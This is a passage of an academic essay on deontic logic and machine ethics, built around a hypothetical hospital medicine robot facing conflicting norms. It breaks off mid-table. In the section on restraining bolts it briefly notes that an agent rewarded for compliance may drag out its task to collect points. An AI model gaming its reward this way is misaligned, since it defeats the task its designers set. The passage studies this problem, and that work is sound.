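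The experiments cannot show whether the principle is true as a moral claim, because most people may be wrong about what morality requires. They also do not determine what an engineer should take O to mean. Henne and colleagues say that philosophers who have a special "ought" in mind need to disclose it and explain why it is better than the ordinary one. It is reasonable to ask the same of an engineer who has a special O in mind.

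*How ought exceeds but implies can* (Bownds, 2017) reprints an abstract with John Turri's theory that an "ought" claim both describes a responsibility and encourages someone to fulfil it, and that the person's ability limits the encouragement. If a robot's battery is flat, a screen that shows "The robot ought to deliver the dose" might therefore strike one nurse as an accurate description and another as a pointless instruction. The message "Dose due at nine, robot unable to deliver, please take over" avoids the problem, whichever reading of "can" the reasoner uses.

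## Handling obligations that conflict

A robot with a full battery may still face two duties that it could fulfil separately but not together. Suppose a dose is due at nine and the patient has just asked for privacy. Norm 1 requires the robot to deliver the dose, and norm 4 forbids it to enter the room.

### From one conflict to every obligation

Let d stand for "the robot delivers the dose" and e for "the robot enters the room". The engineers define delivery as entering the room and handing over the dose, so d entails e. In SDL:

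1. O(d), norm 1.
2. O(e), from line 1 by inheritance.
3. O(¬e), from norm 4 and the patient's request.
4. ¬O(¬e), from line 2 by axiom D.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so a prover can derive anything from the code. Deleting axiom D removes line 4, and the contradiction goes with it. But two more steps are still available:

5. O(e ∧ ¬e), from lines 2 and 3.
6. O(q), for any q, from line 5 by inheritance, since a contradiction entails every statement.

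Line 5 uses aggregation, a rule that follows from axiom K and necessitation and joins two obligations into one. By line 6 the robot ought to deliver the dose, throw it away and set fire to the ward. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The code is now consistent but useless, because it makes every act both obligatory and forbidden.

To stop the explosion, one has to give up a second rule as well:

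| Rules given up | Obligations in the privacy case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D | Everything | The code no longer guides the robot |
| D and aggregation | O(d), O(e) and O(¬e), but not O(e ∧ ¬e) | The robot can't combine duties, even compatible ones |
| D and inheritance | O(d), O(¬e) and the impossible O(d ∧ ¬e) | The ban on entering no longer covers delivering |

Both repairs also block a conclusion that the hospital would want. Suppose another ward requires only that the robot or a nurse deliver the dose, O(d ∨ n). If the patient's request forbids the robot to deliver it, O(¬d), then the nurse ought to, O(n). Deriving this requires aggregation to get O((d ∨ n) ∧ ¬d) and then inheritance to get O(n). If the logic lacks one of these rules, the robot stays outside and has no reason to call anyone.

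A tempting compromise keeps inheritance but joins two obligations only when they are consistent with each other. This blocks line 5, but the explosion comes back by another route. Let c stand for "the robot opens the morphine cabinet":

1. O(e ∨ c), from O(e) by inheritance.
2. O((e ∨ c) ∧ ¬e), from line 1 and O(¬e), which are consistent with each other.
3. O(c), from line 2 by inheritance.

Line 1 is Ross's inference, which caused no problem in a planner that satisfied all its obligations together, but does here because no planner can satisfy both O(e) and O(¬e).

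### Letting the stronger norm win

Most engineers keep these axioms and control which norms take effect. The simplest method ranks the norms once. If the hospital ranks norm 4 above norm 1, the reasoner sets norm 1 aside when the two conflict and returns F(e). With the opposite ranking, it returns O(d). Anyone can read and check such a list, but because the ranking is fixed, the result is the same whether the drug is a vitamin pill or insulin.

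John Horty's default logic is more flexible. It treats each norm as a default, or defeasible rule. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) illustrates this with a case from Plato: one ought to return what one has borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

If norms 1 and 4 are equally strong, default logic produces two coherent sets of conclusions. In one the robot enters and delivers, and in the other it stays out. The engineer then has to choose between a credulous and a cautious reading, as in constrained input/output logic:

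- **Credulous:** the robot has both duties, O(d) and O(¬e), but not O(d ∧ ¬e), because no set contains both. Duties within a single set still combine, so the robot also ought to deliver *and* record.
- **Cautious:** the robot has only the duty that both sets support, O(d ∨ ¬e), "deliver or stay out".

The cautious answer still forbids the robot from entering the room and leaving without handing over the dose, because that would break both norms.

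Piazza and Sabatini defend the credulous reading because they think a sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. In their logic, each norm is a rule of inference with two lists attached, one of statements that the premises must entail and one of statements that they must not entail. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night, so "it is night" goes on the second list. Similarly, "the patient has called for help" could be added to Norm 4's second list. An auditor who reads the proof of F(e) would then see what could have defeated it.

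Piazza and Sabatini's logic also handles norms that block one another in a circle. Suppose three patients ring at once, and the robot should go to A unless it is going to B, to B unless it is going to C, and to C unless it is going to A. Raymond Reiter's original default logic yields no coherent set of conclusions here, and neither does an answer-set program with these three rules. Piazza and Sabatini use a variant in which a default may not undermine the assumptions of defaults already applied. It yields three sets, each sending the robot to a different patient.

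The credulous reading works well for listing the reasons on each side, but less well for a planner, because it gives the robot two goals that it cannot achieve together.

Defeasible deontic logic, developed by Guido Governatori and colleagues, is designed to draw conclusions cautiously. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes its parts. Besides defeasible rules, it has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. A superiority relation states which of two conflicting rules wins, and constitutive norms state that one thing counts as another. For example, a driver may turn right at a red light if it is safe, but software treats this as an exception to "do not proceed at a red light" only if somebody has entered "turning right counts as proceeding".

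The medicine robot likewise needs to know that delivering counts as entering. Once the engineer has written rules that make this conflict explicit, the output is:

| What the engineer adds | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither O(d) nor F(e) |
| Norm 4 is superior to norm 1 | F(e) |
| Norm 1 is superior to norm 4 | O(d) |
| A defeater that blocks norm 4 when the patient has called for help | O(d) if the patient has called, otherwise neither |

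The reasoning is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the code. But the logic handles only single statements and their negations, so in a tie it cannot derive "deliver or stay out" and does not forbid the robot from walking in and leaving without delivering.

### Adding up what each choice costs

Some conflicts involve more than two norms, and several minor norms may together matter more than a major one. Ciabattoni and colleagues handle this with weak constraints, which are lines of an answer-set program that an answer set may violate for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

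Suppose the patient shares the room with a neighbour who may be asleep. The engineer could write:

```
:~ -O(deliver). [3:2]
:~ privacy, -F(enter). [2:2]
:~ neighbour_asleep, -F(enter). [2:2]
```

The first line charges 3 points, at level 2, to any answer set without a duty to deliver. The other two each charge 2 points to an answer set that doesn't forbid entering when their condition holds. Further lines make it impossible to deliver without entering, and reject any answer set in which the robot fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden. The totals are:

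| Situation | Deliver | Stay out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wants privacy | 2 | 3 | O(deliver) |
| The patient wants privacy and the neighbour is asleep | 4 | 3 | F(enter) |

If the engineer moves the first line to level 3, the robot makes the delivery no matter how many lower-priority norms it breaks. If she leaves it at level 2 and lowers its weight to 2, the first situation has two equally good answer sets. If the robot then takes whichever one the solver finds first, the solver's search order determines what the robot does.

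Robert Kowalski and Ken Satoh treat an obligation as a goal with a second-best way of satisfying it. The robot's goals would be "deliver, or there is a missed dose" and "stay out, or there is an intrusion". It can satisfy both by delivering and intruding, or by staying out and missing the dose. It ought to do whatever is common to all the best ways of satisfying the goals. If the hospital prefers an intrusion to a missed dose, the result is O(d), an obligation to deliver. Ciabattoni and colleagues object that Kowalski and Satoh offer no systematic way to define such preferences.

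Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson have tried to learn the preferences from ethicists. Their programs, which include GenEth, score each option by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, go through a case close to the robot's. A patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. The scores might be:

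| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The ethicists' verdict is "don't notify". The program applies inductive logic programming to a set of such verdicts, searching for a rule that fits them all. The rule it found is that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or forgo a large benefit. If the medicine robot follows only this rule, it will stay out of a lucid patient's room even when the dose is vital, but will enter if the patient is delirious and would come to harm without the dose.

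Hooker and Kim object that the method rests on intuition. They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions and that professional ethicists do no better than others. When ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine choose, but doing nothing is also a choice, as it is for a robot outside the door at nine.

They also criticize the scores for autonomy. If a company could raise its share price by having an innocent manager jailed, and 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point, violating the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to protect her. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This objection is strong against a system that adds up scores across people, but weaker against the learned rule, which never lets benefits outweigh a fully autonomous decision.

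Hooker and Kim propose replacing intuition with tests of whether an agent's reasons are coherent. An agent violates someone's autonomy only by interfering with that person's plan of action, and a mere preference is not a plan. They conclude that notifying the overseer does not in itself violate the patient's autonomy, although the ethicists judged that it does. By the same test, the robot may not walk in on a patient who is washing, but it does not violate a patient's autonomy by being in the room when the patient simply dislikes having it there. Plans can have conditions, so an urgent delivery does not interfere with the plans of a patient who agreed at admission to be disturbed for urgent doses.

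Hooker and Kim say that only matters of fact are then left to human judgement. But many people think patients may decide who comes into their room even if they have no plans there. Those people will see the verdict as a reason to reject the definition, and they will then still be relying on intuition to decide the matter.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached defeasible deontic logic to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their normative supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into rules, runs a theorem prover and removes the actions that break a norm. The learner then picks the best remaining action. If every action breaks a norm, a "lesser evil" module scores each action by how much of the set of norms it violates. In the privacy case, delivering and staying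 out each break one norm, so the module would need to be told which norm matters more.

They tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts too, for extra points. The "vegan" norms forbid this, and the "vegetarian" norms forbid eating only the blue ghost. Ciabattoni and colleagues later replaced the prover with their weak constraints and compared the results over 1,000 games:

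| Norms and reasoner | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, defeasible logic | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, weak constraints | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, defeasible logic | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, weak constraints | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

Some violations are unavoidable, for example when a Pac-Man forbidden to eat ghosts is stuck between two frightened ones and has to eat one. Ciabattoni and colleagues think their vegetarian version wins less often because it will lose the game to avoid eating a ghost. Whoever wrote the norms may not have meant to rank a ghost's life above Pac-Man's.

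Later versions build the norms into the training. Neufeld's 2022 version uses the prover to decide when to punish the learner. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalizes each violation instead of rewarding each act of compliance. An agent that earns points for compliance may drag out its task to collect more. For example, a medicine robot might keep waiting outside a closed door to earn points for respecting privacy.

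The penalties have to be the right size to enforce a ranking of norms. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to calculate them. Its test case is a merchant who must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, must avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market goes through one such area. Given only the norm against entering dangerous areas, the merchant walks in circles near his home. When the deadline is added, he crosses the unavoidable dangerous area but stays out of a second one, even though going through it would bring him more goods.

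The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market is the more important norm. The merchant probably needs less pressure to go to the market because he already earns rewards for selling there. An auditor who assumed that a larger penalty meant a higher priority would rank the two norms in the wrong order. Calculating the penalties for these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

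In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) search for penalties by trial and error so that neural networks can learn norms in larger environments. They also give up strict rankings, in which a lower norm may never outweigh a higher one. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions will stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. A medicine robot whose highest norm was privacy might never leave the pharmacy, since on any round it could come upon a patient undressing.

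One method is to choose among the trained agents by adding up the game score and the agent's compliance with each norm, all on comparable scales. Compliance with a norm of rank k counts b^k times as much as the score. With b = 10, a norm of rank 1 counts 10 times as much as the score and a norm of rank 2 counts 100 times as much. A small increase in violations of the higher norm is then acceptable if violations of the lower norm fall more than ten times as much. Raising b brings the result closer to a strict ranking. In one test, raising b made compliance with the higher norm only slightly better and compliance with the lower one much worse.

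One pair of norms in their experiments conflicts directly. Pac-Man must never eat a ghost, but he must eat one before his score reaches 100, and the second norm has priority. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, using the same penalties for both:

| Algorithm | Games in which Pac-Man ate no ghost in time | Violations of the ban per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
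| PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |

The PPO agents resolve the conflict as intended and eat about one ghost per game. The DQN agents mostly obey the ban, so they often break the higher-priority norm, and they also lose most of their games. The search had tuned the penalties for PPO, which puts DQN at a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, the results show that an agent's behaviour can reflect a different ranking of norms from the one written in the code.

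### Whether both duties can be real

Ciabattoni and colleagues use a version of Plato's case in which a woman has agreed to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. Her duties conflict, but everyone knows that her duty to her child comes first. Philosophers usually reserve the word "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. A better candidate is Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the resistance and staying with his mother. Gupta and colleagues' program permits either choice.

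Defenders of axiom D say that the woman has only one duty, all things considered. In the terms of the philosopher W. D. Ross (not Alf Ross, of the letter paradox), the dinner is a *prima facie* duty, one that would bind her if nothing weightier opposed it. On this view O stands for the final verdict, and conflicts occur only among the considerations behind it. In a tie, the duty is to do one thing or the other, which is the cautious answer, O(d ∨ ¬e). Someone who believes in dilemmas will prefer the credulous answer, O(d) and O(¬e). An engineer who chooses between these settings in a default reasoner therefore takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

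Believers in dilemmas often point to symmetrical cases. If two patients are in equal danger and only one dose is left, nothing about either patient cancels the duty to help the other. Defenders of D can reply that the duty was always to save one or the other. That reply is less convincing for Sartre's student, whose two duties are so different that it is hard to call them equally strong. Weighted constraints cannot represent such a case. Ciabattoni and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable.

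The main argument on the other side is that a verdict should tell someone what to do, and "deliver and don't deliver" does not. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, gives a legal version of this argument based on Kant, in which a just legal system has to make everyone's rights and duties consistent. If two enforceable duties seem to conflict, the law is unfinished and lawmakers or courts have to revise it; we should not conclude that a person must break one of the duties. This is persuasive for a hospital's code, which the hospital can amend, but it does not show that *ethical* dilemmas are impossible, because Wright's requirement applies only to duties that a state may enforce.

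Nair describes a conciliatory reply to people who demand that a logic be neutral in moral disputes. One can concede that a system with contested theorems isn't logic in the strict sense and call it a formal theory instead. The theory can still be useful, but it has no special authority and has to be defended against moral arguments like any other theory. By that standard, a hospital that adopts axiom D cannot defend it to a bereaved family by saying that logic requires it.

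### What the losing duty leaves behind

If the robot enters and delivers a vital dose, it or the hospital may owe the patient an apology. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that people who break one of two conflicting obligations may reasonably regret it, even when they are sure they acted for the best. This regret is hard to explain if the broken obligation had simply lapsed.

But regret doesn't prove that there are dilemmas. W. D. Ross thought that only one of the conflicting duties is binding, but that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the other person. A driver who hits a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible and may want to apologize, although he broke no duty. The patient has lost some privacy whichever theory of obligation is correct, and that loss may be enough to create a new duty to explain.

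The hospital can therefore require an apology without settling the dispute. But the robot needs to distinguish three situations in which it enters a room after the patient has asked it to stay out. If the patient withdrew the request, nobody owes anything. If the robot entered to deliver a vital dose, it should explain why. If it entered because it ignored the request, it should apologize, and the engineers need a fault report.

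Many systems discard the information needed for this. If the robot delivers, the following remains of norm 4:

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Credulous default logic, in a tie | The conclusion O(¬e) |
| Defeasible deontic logic | A tag showing that the ban is not provable, as if nobody had asked for privacy |
| Weighted constraints | A cost of 2, but no ban in the answer set |
| Kowalski and Satoh's goals | The statement that there is an intrusion |
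| The Andersons' scores | −2 for autonomy |

With weighted constraints, a rule such as "if entering is forbidden and the robot enters, apologize" never fires, because the program rejects every answer set in which the robot does something forbidden. The rule has to refer to the facts instead, as in "if the patient has asked for privacy and the robot enters, explain why". This version works in all five systems, as long as the patient's request stays in the robot's memory after norm 4 has been overridden.

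### Who sets the priorities

Somebody has to decide how much privacy matters compared with medicine, and the Andersons ask ethicists. Wright discusses an online experiment in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Most would have it kill one person to save five, and most preferred to spare the young over the old, the fit over the overweight and people of high status over people of low status. Wright considers these preferences largely irrelevant, because no group may impose its ethical views on everyone else. In Wright's view, only public law of a kind everyone could consent to has the authority to settle conflicts between people's rights. On that view, a ward manager may decide whether a delivery comes before charging the battery, but where the law lets patients refuse treatment, she may not put her timetable ahead of that right.

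Software can also produce priorities that nobody chose. Ciabattoni and colleagues convert a list of preferences into levels automatically. Norms that outrank no others go to the lowest level, the norms directly above them to the next, and so on. The method doesn't work if the preferences form a circle, as when delivery outranks privacy, privacy outranks quiet and quiet outranks delivery. A gap in the list is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital has said only that delivery matters more than tidiness. Privacy isn't above anything on the list, so it goes to the lowest level with tidiness, and delivery now outranks privacy although nobody compared the two.

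A wrong priority has no visible effect while the norms agree, which is most of the time. An auditor can look for one by running the nine o'clock case with different stakes, replacing a vitamin with insulin, or a patient who is washing with one who has collapsed. If the verdict never changes, the ranking is probably too rigid. A robot that avoids a whole corridor, like the car in the garage, may have a norm that outranks everything else. The auditor should also swap the priorities of norms 1 and 4, retraining the robot if it learned them. If its behavior stays the same, some other component, perhaps the scheduler, is settling the conflict between the patient's medicine and privacy.

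## Identifying the metaethical assumptions of a finished system

An auditor can swap norms 1 and 4 to see which one takes priority in the robot's reasoning. The hospital's ethics committee may ask more generally whether the software assumes a particular view of morality before anyone enters a norm. A builder might reply that it can't, because the reasoner contains only logic.

### The demand for neutrality

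The builder's reply relies on what Nair calls a neutrality thesis, that an adequate deontic logic does not constrain which ethical theory is correct. If a logic ruled out Kant's ban on lying even to a murderer, for example, the thesis would count against that logic even if Kant was wrong. This objection differs from a paradox such as Ross's, which gives us a reason to doubt a theorem. Someone who demands neutrality can accept that a theorem is true and still deny that logic should settle the matter.

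Nair compares this with a dispute about ordinary predicate logic, where "at least one thing exists" is a theorem. Nobody doubts that something exists, but some logicians want to remove the theorem because they consider it an empirical matter. Another argument, similar to Charlow's about competent speakers, is that O(p ∧ q) → O(p) can't be true just because of what "ought" means, since some clear-headed moral philosophers reject it even after hearing the arguments for it.

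If we applied this standard consistently, very little would remain. Believers in dilemmas reject axiom D, and actualists reject inheritance. Without these, a logic can still require that logically equivalent sentences have the same status, but according to Innala, Routley and Plumwood argue against that rule too. They think some dilemmas make a contradiction obligatory, and they give up the rule to avoid deontic explosion.

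Innala thinks that no deontic logic can be neutral, and he sees the same problem in other logics. For instance, a logic of time for Newton's universe differs from one for Einstein's. He thinks the best we can get is relative neutrality, which rankings of worlds provide because the same formal structure fits many ethical theories.

Nair's conciliatory answer is to call such a system a formal theory instead of a logic. Its simplicity and coherence can still count in its favour. He prefers to reject neutrality, because he doubts there are any truths that no competent, clear-headed person would reject. He admits he has not argued for this view.

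On either answer, "it is only logic" does not support the claim that a reasoner is ethically neutral. The builder should make a narrower, testable claim, such as "this reasoner accepts a code with contrary duties and does not derive O(accept) from O(accept ∧ finish)".

Even a system that draws on several ethical traditions favours some of them. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) calls its framework "ecumenical". The framework includes principles of generalization, autonomy and utility, all in a deontological form. The system derives test propositions about a planned action from these principles and counts the action as ethical only if the propositions are true. An action with the best consequences can therefore fail because it violates someone's autonomy, a verdict that a utilitarian would dispute. The paper leaves the full defence of its principles to other works,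 so a hospital that installed the system would be taking those principles as given.

A test without moral premises may forbid too little. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, considers a machine that applies Kant's categorical imperative by checking whether the maxim behind an action is consistent. He warns that this test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. A builder can add rules to give the test content, but then much of the ethics comes from those rules.

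### What a ranking leaves open

It would be a mistake to conclude that a reasoner full of true ought-sentences presupposes moral facts. Innala divides a logical system into four parts:

1. The formulas, such as O(d).
2. Their readings in ordinary language, such as "the robot ought to deliver".
3. The formal semantics, which defines when a formula is true in a model.
4. The intuitive semantics, which explains what the model represents.

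The ranking of the medicine robot's four outcomes belongs to the formal semantics. O(d) is true in that model because the robot delivers in outcome 1, which is at the top. Only the intuitive semantics explains what puts an outcome at the top, and people can disagree about that without changing a single formula. Suppose two hospitals disagree about whether outcome 2 (the robot delivers but makes no entry) is better than outcome 3 (it does neither):

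| Reading | What the ranking represents | The hospitals' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Which outcomes really are better, or really fit what morality requires | At least one hospital is mistaken |
| Relativist | The standard of a particular hospital or community | Both can be right, each by its own standard |
| Expressivist | The preferences of whoever accepts the ought-sentences | Their preferences conflict, though neither need be wrong about any fact |

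Theories can make "ought" depend on a standard in several ways. In *Normative Language in Context*, Silk (2019) calls the contextualist approach influential. On this approach, the content of a sentence depends on the context in which it is said. "The robot ought to deliver" might concern the hospital's code when a nurse says it and the law when a judge does. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) propose a constructivist definition, on which "S ought to do p" is true if p follows from S's own evaluative attitudes. Applying this to the robot would require deciding whether it has such attitudes or whether the hospital's can stand in for them.

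An auditor can't tell from the content of a ranking which reading its designers accept. Vayrynen points out that moral realists include both consequentialists and non-consequentialists, so finding that a robot ranks outcomes by their benefits is evidence of consequentialism but not of realism.

### Silk's ordering expressivism

In *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, Silk (2015) works out the expressivist reading in detail. He keeps the standard semantics but interprets the ranking as weak preference, which means either preferring one outcome to another or being indifferent between them. Preference suits an expressivist because it guides action and need not be a belief about what is good. It also has its own logic, which decision theorists have studied for decades.

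On this reading, "the robot has to deliver" expresses a preference ranking in which the robot delivers in *all* of the speaker's most preferred outcomes. "The robot doesn't have to deliver" expresses a ranking in which it fails to deliver in *some* of them. No ranking fits both, so anyone who accepted both sentences would have incoherent preferences. This explains the contradiction without appealing to moral facts. Whether expressivists can explain every complex sentence in a similar way is a separate debate, known as the embedding problem.

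The robot doesn't need preferences of its own for this to work, because the preferences can belong to the pharmacist or to whoever else accepts the code.

Silk also distinguishes being undecided between two outcomes from liking them equally. He represents an undecided person by a set of rankings, one for each way in which she could coherently make up her mind. She considers something required only if every ranking in the set requires it, and permitted only if every ranking permits it. Suppose the record system is offline and the robot has to choose between outcomes 2 and 3:

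| The hospital's state of mind | Rankings in the set | Does it consider delivery required? | Does it consider delivery permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery is better | 2 above 3 | yes | yes |
| Both are equally good | 2 level with 3 | no | yes |
| Undecided | 2 above 3, 3 above 2, and 2 level with 3 | no | no |

The last row means that the hospital has no view yet on delivery. It doesn't mean that the hospital considers delivery forbidden, since only one of the three rankings forbids it. If an engineer enters a tie because the ethics committee hasn't decided, the robot is permitted to deliver even though nobody granted that permission.

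Silk would recognize undecided people by their putting off the choice, and a robot could likewise put off a choice by asking a nurse. He treats incomparability as a third state, distinct from indecision and indifference. A parent who can save only one of two children may have thought the matter through and still prefer neither option. Offering the parent a free box of tissues for saving one of them would not settle the choice, though it would if the parent were merely indifferent.

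### Chrisman's two interpretations of one rule

In *Metanormative Theory and the Meaning of Deontic Modals*, Chrisman separates the question of when an ought-sentence is true from that of why it has that truth condition. He starts from the usual rule, on which "ought p" is true if p holds in every world in a set that depends on the context, and changes it to meet an objection by the philosopher Peter Geach. "John beats up Tom" and "Tom is beaten up by John" are true in the same worlds, but "John ought to beat up Tom" doesn't seem equivalent to "Tom ought to be beaten up by John". Chrisman's book *The Meaning of 'Ought'* calls sentences like "John ought to beat up Tom" agentive, because they concern what somebody is to do.

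In the revised rule, "ought" can apply to a prescription, such as "Robot, deliver the dose!" Prescriptions are legitimate or illegitimate under a norm, rather than true or false. "The robot ought to deliver the dose" is true if this prescription is legitimate for every relevant pair of a possible world and a possible norm.

Chrisman offers two explanations of why the sentence has this truth condition:

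- A representationalist says that the sentence represents a part of reality that includes possible worlds and possible norms. This commits her to the existence of such things, or of substitutes for them, which Chrisman counts as a cost.
- An inferentialist says that the truth condition describes what speakers commit themselves to. Someone who asserts the sentence has to accept the prescription to deliver, and has to defend it if challenged, perhaps by citing a more general norm.

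The truth condition is the same under both explanations, so a program that calculates it gives no evidence for either. *On the Meaning of 'Ought'* (Chrisman 2012) argues that versions of realism and expressivism can also be adapted to the possible-worlds semantics.

A theorem prover only derives O(d) from some formulas and derives others from it. This does not by itself support an inferentialist view of O(d), because the prover handles "the patient is in bed" in the same way, and that sentence surely describes the world.

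### Whether stored premises are treated as facts

Innala raises the strongest objection to this tolerance. He argues that mainstream deontic logic presupposes cognitivism, which he defines as the assumption that genuine ought-sentences have truth values. Formulas such as ¬O(d) and O(d) → O(r) apply ordinary connectives to ought-formulas, and logicians define those connectives in terms of truth and falsity. He thinks someone who denies that O(d) can be true or false cannot justifiably apply these connectives to it. Goranko presents one side of Jørgensen's dilemma in similar terms, saying that if we define logical consequence by truth, there can be no deontic consequence.

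Software seems to strengthen the objection. A prover may store O(d), meaning "d is obligatory," in the same list as "the patient is in bed" and use both as premises in the same way. If two sensors disagree about whether the patient is in bed, at least one is wrong, and the robot has good reason to discard a reading. If two people supply conflicting moral premises and the robot discards one for the same reason, it treats their disagreement as a factual error.

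The objection shows that these systems need ought-sentences that behave like statements when combined with "not" and "if". But Silk and Chrisman each explain this behaviour without assuming that moral facts make the sentences true. Innala himself allows that a ranking of worlds can represent a norm-giver's will just as well as the worlds' intrinsic value.

Some systems assume more than this. Rule R14, for example, gives the robot an intention only if the duty it believes in is also real. A realist can take this to mean that the belief must match a moral fact, and a relativist that it must match the hospital's current code, but an expressivist would have to explain what "real" adds.

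A builder can also keep moral and factual premises apart. In Kim and colleagues' framework, machine learning supplies facts, including facts about what people value, but these facts can never serve as ethical principles. Kim and colleagues want to avoid what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks. Keeping the premises apart stops a system from treating common opinion as a moral standard, though it does not settle what makes a principle correct.

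### Where working systems lean

Even when the formulas allow every reading, engineers often fill in a system as if there were one correct morality for everyone.

A system's norms may leave out the agent. The norm O(h | f), "given a fall, help the patient up", then applies to every robot on the ward, including one without a lifting arm. This notation assumes universalizability, the Kantian idea that if one person has a duty in certain circumstances, so does everyone else in those circumstances. Innala notes that this principle fails in Feldman's utilitarianism, where a person's duties depend on which worlds she can still bring about. On such a theory, the robot without the arm might have to call a nurse instead.

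They may also fail to record whose norm it is. Innala's example of a plain moral truth is that John ought not to pour boiling water over Katie. But if the two are textile engineers testing protective clothing, he says, a different ranking determines their professional obligations, and the sentence is no longer true. A reasoner with only one obligation operator, O, can't record which ranking applies. If one ward requires robots to enter during meals and another forbids it, axiom D makes the combined rules inconsistent, unless the engineer specifies that each rule applies only on its own ward.

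Giving each ward its own operator would remove the contradiction without committing the hospital to relativism. A realist could use these operators to record what each ward requires and add another for what the robot really ought to do.

Finally, the engineer may enter a single ranking even though people disagree. Suppose half of the ethics committee ranks outcome 2 above outcome 3, and the other half ranks 3 above 2. With one ranking, the robot's answer about delivering while the system is offline looks as settled as its answer about false entries. If the engineer stores both rankings, the reasoner can report that everyone accepts O(¬r | ¬d), the ban on recording a dose that the robot did not deliver, but that the committee is divided about delivering while the system is offline.

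The robot still has to act at nine o'clock, so the hospital may reasonably choose one ranking for it to follow. The screen should then show "Hospital policy is to deliver", because "The robot ought to deliver" hides the disagreement.

### Lokhorst's meta-ethical robot

In 2011, the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst sketched a robot that could reason about its own moral reasoning. He called the field computational meta-ethics. His concern was partly practical, since a robot's list of dos and don'ts may be inconsistent or incomplete, depending on the logic the robot applies to it.

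The robot keeps one set of deontic principles, taken from Mally's system of 1926, and combines it with seven logics that interpret "if" differently. A monitoring module accepts a combination only if it passes four tests:

- **T1:** p → O(p), "whatever is the case is obligatory", must not be a theorem.
- **T2:** O(p) → p, "whatever is obligatory is the case", must not be a theorem.
- **T3:** O(p ∨ q) → (O(p) ∨ O(q)) must not be a theorem. Otherwise, a duty to take one of two lifts would imply a duty to take a particular one.
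- **D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p) must be a theorem.

For each formula, a theorem prover looks for a proof while another program looks for a counterexample, and the search ends when either succeeds. The table shows which formulas are theorems:

| Logic of "if" | T1 | T2 | T3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak logic of strict implication | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
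| Intuitionistic logic | yes | no | no | yes |
| R | no | no | no | no |
| RM | no | no | yes | no |
| RM3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| KR | no | no | no | yes |

The last four are relevance logics, which are designed to require some connection between the two parts of a conditional. Only KR passes all the tests.

Lokhorst did this with free, general-purpose software. The prover needed several hours to derive T1 and T2 in Łukasiewicz's logic, and one counterexample required some human ingenuity. R and KR are also undecidable, so no program can settle every formula in them. Lokhorst says that endless indecision would be fatal for a robot in a hospital, although it did not occur in these cases.

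Lokhorst took the program's standards from Mally and his commentators, and those standards determine the result. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas would want D *not* to be a theorem, and would then select R from the same table. Lokhorst also mentions a possible further test, that no "ought" should follow from a plain fact. Of the seven combinations, only the one with R passes this test, so adding it to the original four would leave no acceptable logic.

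Lokhorst describes the design as only a proof of concept. It can detect what Innala calls strong non-neutrality, where different semantics make different formulas valid, but not weak non-neutrality, where the valid formulas are the same but the models reflect different ethical theories. Van Berkel and Lyon's two semantics for obligation, one with utilities and one without, differ only in the second way.

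### An audit table

An auditor therefore has to test the whole robot as well as its theorems. Each input below helps show whether a formal feature affects what the system does. Even if it does, the designers may not believe the corresponding thesis, because they may have chosen the feature for speed or out of habit. To find out whether they are realists, relativists or expressivists, the auditor has to ask them what would make an entry in the code mistaken.

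| Formal feature | Ethical or metaethical thesis | Test input | Design without it |
|---|---|---|---|
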